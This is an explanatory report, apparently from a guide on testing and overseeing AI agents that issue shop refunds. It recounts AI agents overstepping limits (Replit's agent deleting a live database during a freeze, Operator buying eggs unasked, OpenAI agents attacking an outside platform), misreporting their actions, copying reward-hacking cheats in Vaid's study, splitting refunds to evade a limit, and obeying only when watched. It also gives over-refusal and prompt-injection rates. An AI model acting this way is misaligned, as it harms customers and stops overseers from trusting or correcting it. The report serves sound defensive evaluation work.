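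The objection is strongest against a single threshold for every tool. A success rate of 95% would mean about 50 wrong delivery changes a month, costing €100 in total, but also 25 wrong small refunds, costing €1,000 in total. Setting each tool's threshold according to the consequences of its errors avoids this. The sharp line between 195 and 196 also matters less if an agent just below it can still work with approval, because the shop then loses about €1 per case in checking time instead of losing the agent entirely.

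## What a passing score leaves untested

An agent that passes has handled cases like those in the qualification set under test conditions, but real use includes other cases and conditions. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025 in which agents that had looked capable in internal assessments failed in use.

### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software. The project was under a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also generated a message incorrectly stating that a rollback wouldn't bring the data back, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

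Schema validation would not have caught the deletion, because a command to delete a database can be valid. A state check would have caught it only in a test case with a freeze in force. The agent's explanation was that it acted after some queries returned nothing. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but an empty query result is easy to add to a test case with a freeze. To catch the false statement about the rollback, the scorer would have to check the log for a call that supports it.

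The other incident involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator bought eggs from the delivery service Instacart without asking first. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database. Operator told the columnist that the total was $19.68.

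OpenAI had tested for this kind of failure. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, before safeguards were added, the model made 13 errors on 100 likely user requests. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then had the model ask the user before completing actions such as purchases, and on 607 tasks it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI therefore knew that Operator would sometimes act without asking, and released it as a limited preview.

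OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That fits a simple calculation. If 13% of requests lead to an error and the model fails to ask for confirmation 8% of the time, about 1% of requests lead to an error that nobody had a chance to stop. But the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If Operator took the request for cheap eggs as an order to buy them, a single misunderstanding could have caused both the purchase and the failure to ask. To find such cases, a test needs shopping requests that don't ask for a purchase, and a check that no order exists afterwards.

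In both incidents, the call was forbidden because of something outside the call. Similarly, the call to refund €40 on P882 is identical before and after the customer confirms it, but it is allowed only after. One remedy is to give the agent permission for a single action. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a permission that allows one address change on one account and then expires. The shop's software could allow one €40 refund on P882 in the same way. Operator had much wider access, because the columnist's login also let it use his saved credit card.

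### Fidelity and aims

Fidelity tests measure how well an agent carries out a task. They don't measure what the agent is trying to achieve, or what it will do if breaking a rule would get it a better result. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents attacked an outside platform during an evaluation, although they recognised that this went beyond their assigned tasks.

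A shop can test whether an agent tends to look for ways around its restrictions by giving it several tasks that it can't complete on its own within the rules. Suppose the agent may refund up to €50 without approval, and a customer is owed €80. The agent could pass the case to a person, or it could send two refunds of €40. Each call would be valid, and the customer would receive the right amount, but the agent would have evaded the limit. These tasks wouldn't show why an agent follows the rules, so one that obeys only when it expects someone to check would also pass.

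### Other requests and longer sessions

An agent's success rate can fall after testing because the mix of requests changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a shop's agent succeeds on 99% of ordinary refunds but only 80% of those that involve a gift card. If 2% of the test cases involve gift cards, its test score will be about 98.6%. After Christmas, when gift cards might account for 20% of refunds, its success rate would fall to 95.2%. The shop should keep a separate score for each common type of request and recalculate the average when the mix changes.

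Live sessions can also last longer than test cases. A test usually starts with an empty conversation and a fresh database, but a real customer may ask about a delivery, change an address and dispute an older order before mentioning the double charge. By then the conversation contains several order numbers, and the shop's rules are far back in the text. The shop can test this by running some of its refund cases both on their own and at the end of long conversations, then comparing the results.

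### Other agents

An agent that follows a rule when it works alone may break it after seeing another agent do so. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

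When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Those cheats came from real teammates, so the difference may have arisen because some problems were easier to cheat on. But when Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents copied it.

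The effect varied between models. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test instead.

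Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

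These results don't show how often agents in a shop would copy each other's violations. All the tasks involved programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Still, the results are strong evidence that a score for one agent may not hold for a team. If the shop's agents share notes, some test cases should include a note from another agent that refunded a customer without confirmation and closed the case successfully.

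Adding a second agent as a checker also helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If each agent misses 5% of bad refunds, the pair will miss only 0.25% when their mistakes are independent, but still 5% when they miss the same ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, and advises against multiplying their success rates unless tests support independence. The shop should test the pair as one system.

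### Changes that void a pass

A passing score applies only to the configuration tested, so Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow and retesting the parts each change affects.

Published results from before and after updates show that scores change. In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3 and repeated its tests (OpenAI, 2025). OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, republishes the scores of OpenAI's coding models for avoiding destructive actions.

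| Update | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o to o3 | Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Operator, GPT-4o to o3 | Is misled by instructions planted in a website or email | 23% | 20% |
| Operator, GPT-4o to o3 | Refuses requests it should accept | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex | Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The rise in confirmations from 92% to 94% could be due to chance, since it means about 12 fewer missed confirmations on 607 tasks. The new Operator model asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test, which is more relevant to someone using it to buy things.

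Updates can also make an agent worse, so a shop can't assume that a newer model is safer with the shop's tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The next generation seems to have improved again, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to lose data or take actions such as unauthorised transactions.

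A passing score can stop being valid when the agent's permissions change, even if the agent makes the same mistakes as before. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to their computers and no sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach). While trying to change `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, the model accidentally deleted the whole folder. In a sandbox, the same error would probably have done little damage. Raising the shop's refund limit from €50 to €300 makes each error more expensive, so the shop must also recalculate the failure rate it can tolerate.

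A small change to the prompt can also have a large effect. One of Vaid's experiments added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence accurately described the process, and the rule against cheating stayed in place. Of the 68 agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that didn't receive it.

### Choosing a smaller retest

Repeating the whole qualification after every change would be expensive, so a smaller retest is reasonable if the shop can say which cases a change should affect. The retest should always include the cases that test forbidden actions, because errors on those cases are serious and a change to one part of the prompt may affect them. The shop can also add every case that uses the changed part, and a random sample of the others in case it has misjudged the effects.

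| Change | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model | The full qualification, with new cases |
| Prompt | A new rule about gift cards | Forbidden actions, gift-card cases and a large random sample |
| Schema | `issue_refund` gets a field for the reason | Forbidden actions, every case with a refund and cases where the agent might confuse it with another tool |
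| Harness | The software starts to shorten long payment lists | Forbidden actions, cases with long results, timeouts and a random sample |
| Permissions | The refund limit rises to €300 | Forbidden actions and enough large refunds to meet the new threshold |

The random sample of 59 cases will usually reveal a change that breaks 5% of cases, but will more often than not miss one that breaks 1%. A clean retest therefore doesn't establish a 99% success rate by itself. It supports the earlier result only if the shop has good reason to think the change didn't affect the other cases.

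The most informative retest runs the old and new configurations on the same cases, so the shop has to keep the old configuration available and specify an exact model version. A product's name isn't enough because it can refer to more than one model. When OpenAI replaced the model in Operator, for example, the version for developers stayed on GPT-4o.

### Checking live runs by hand

Once the agent is working alone, people need to read some of its runs to see whether the test result still holds. Vaid's method for checking submissions would work well for this. A program flagged submissions for possible cheating, and reviewers read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest, in shuffled order and without knowing which experimental condition each came from. Vaid's reviewers were language models, but a team should use people, at least until it has measured how often model reviewers make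 mistakes.

Suppose the agent issues 500 small refunds in a month, and the shop's rules flag 20 of them. Staff read all 20 and find three real errors. They also read 48 of the other 480 refunds and find one error. Because they read only a tenth of that group, the one error stands for about ten:

$$\text{estimated errors} = 3 + \frac{1}{0.1} = 13$$

That estimate is 2.6% of all refunds, well above the shop's 1% limit, though the staff saw only four errors, which is 0.8% of 500 and seems to meet the limit. The estimate is very uncertain, because the unread refunds could plausibly bring the number of unflagged errors to more than 40. Even if the monthly samples contained no errors, the shop would need about six months of them to rule out a 1% failure rate among the unflagged refunds.

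The sample should be larger after an update and when a new type of request appears. Reviewers should use the log and the shop's records rather than the agent's summary, which may be wrong. Lemkin's agent described the recovery options incorrectly, and Operator misreported its spending.

The shop also needs to record how many refunds the agent handled and which configuration it used. Five errors in a month mean little without the number of refunds, and a change in the error rate is hard to explain without knowing what else changed. It is also easy to read too much into a trend. Pan and colleagues studied two years of records from self-driving cars, in which Waymo's vehicles seemed to leave autonomous mode less often per mile over time. When the researchers allowed for more month-to-month variation than a simple random process would produce, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change.

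### Giving access in stages

The shop can gather evidence from real customers before it takes the largest risks by giving the agent read access first, then reversible writes, and only then refunds. Each stage reveals something that the previous one can't:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looks up orders and payments, and records the refund it would make | Whether it opens the right records and proposes the right refunds for real customers |
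| Reversible writes | Adds notes and puts deliveries on hold | How it handles real confirmations, timeouts and retries, and whether staff can undo its changes |
| Small refunds | Sends refunds of up to €50 without approval | How customers respond, including those who try to obtain money they aren't owed |
| Large refunds | Proposes them for a person to approve | Whether its proposals are good enough to consider more access later |

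In the read-only stage, with 500 small refunds a month, the shop can compare 299 of the agent's proposals with its staff's decisions in less than three weeks. If they all match and the staff were right, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent chooses the wrong payment or amount at most 1% of the time. This stage doesn't test what the agent does after a refund times out, because no refund runs.

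Reversible writes cover part of that gap. An agent that puts a delivery on hold twice does little harm, and the shop can see from the log whether it checked the first attempt before trying again. The result may not fully apply to `issue_refund`, which can return different errors, so the shop should still test refund timeouts in a simulated environment. While testing reversible writes, the shop should also confirm that an undo function works, before it needs one in an incident like Lemkin's.

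Software has to enforce these stages. The columnist thought of his request to Operator as a search, but the agent had a login that let it buy things. In the read-only stage, the shop's agent should have credentials that can't change any records. After the database incident, Replit's chief executive likewise announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

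The shop should also be able to withdraw the agent's autonomous access. If the agent takes a forbidden action or someone changes its configuration, the shop can require approval for every refund again until the cause is clear or the retest is complete. At about €1 per check and 500 small refunds a month, a week of approvals costs a little over €100.
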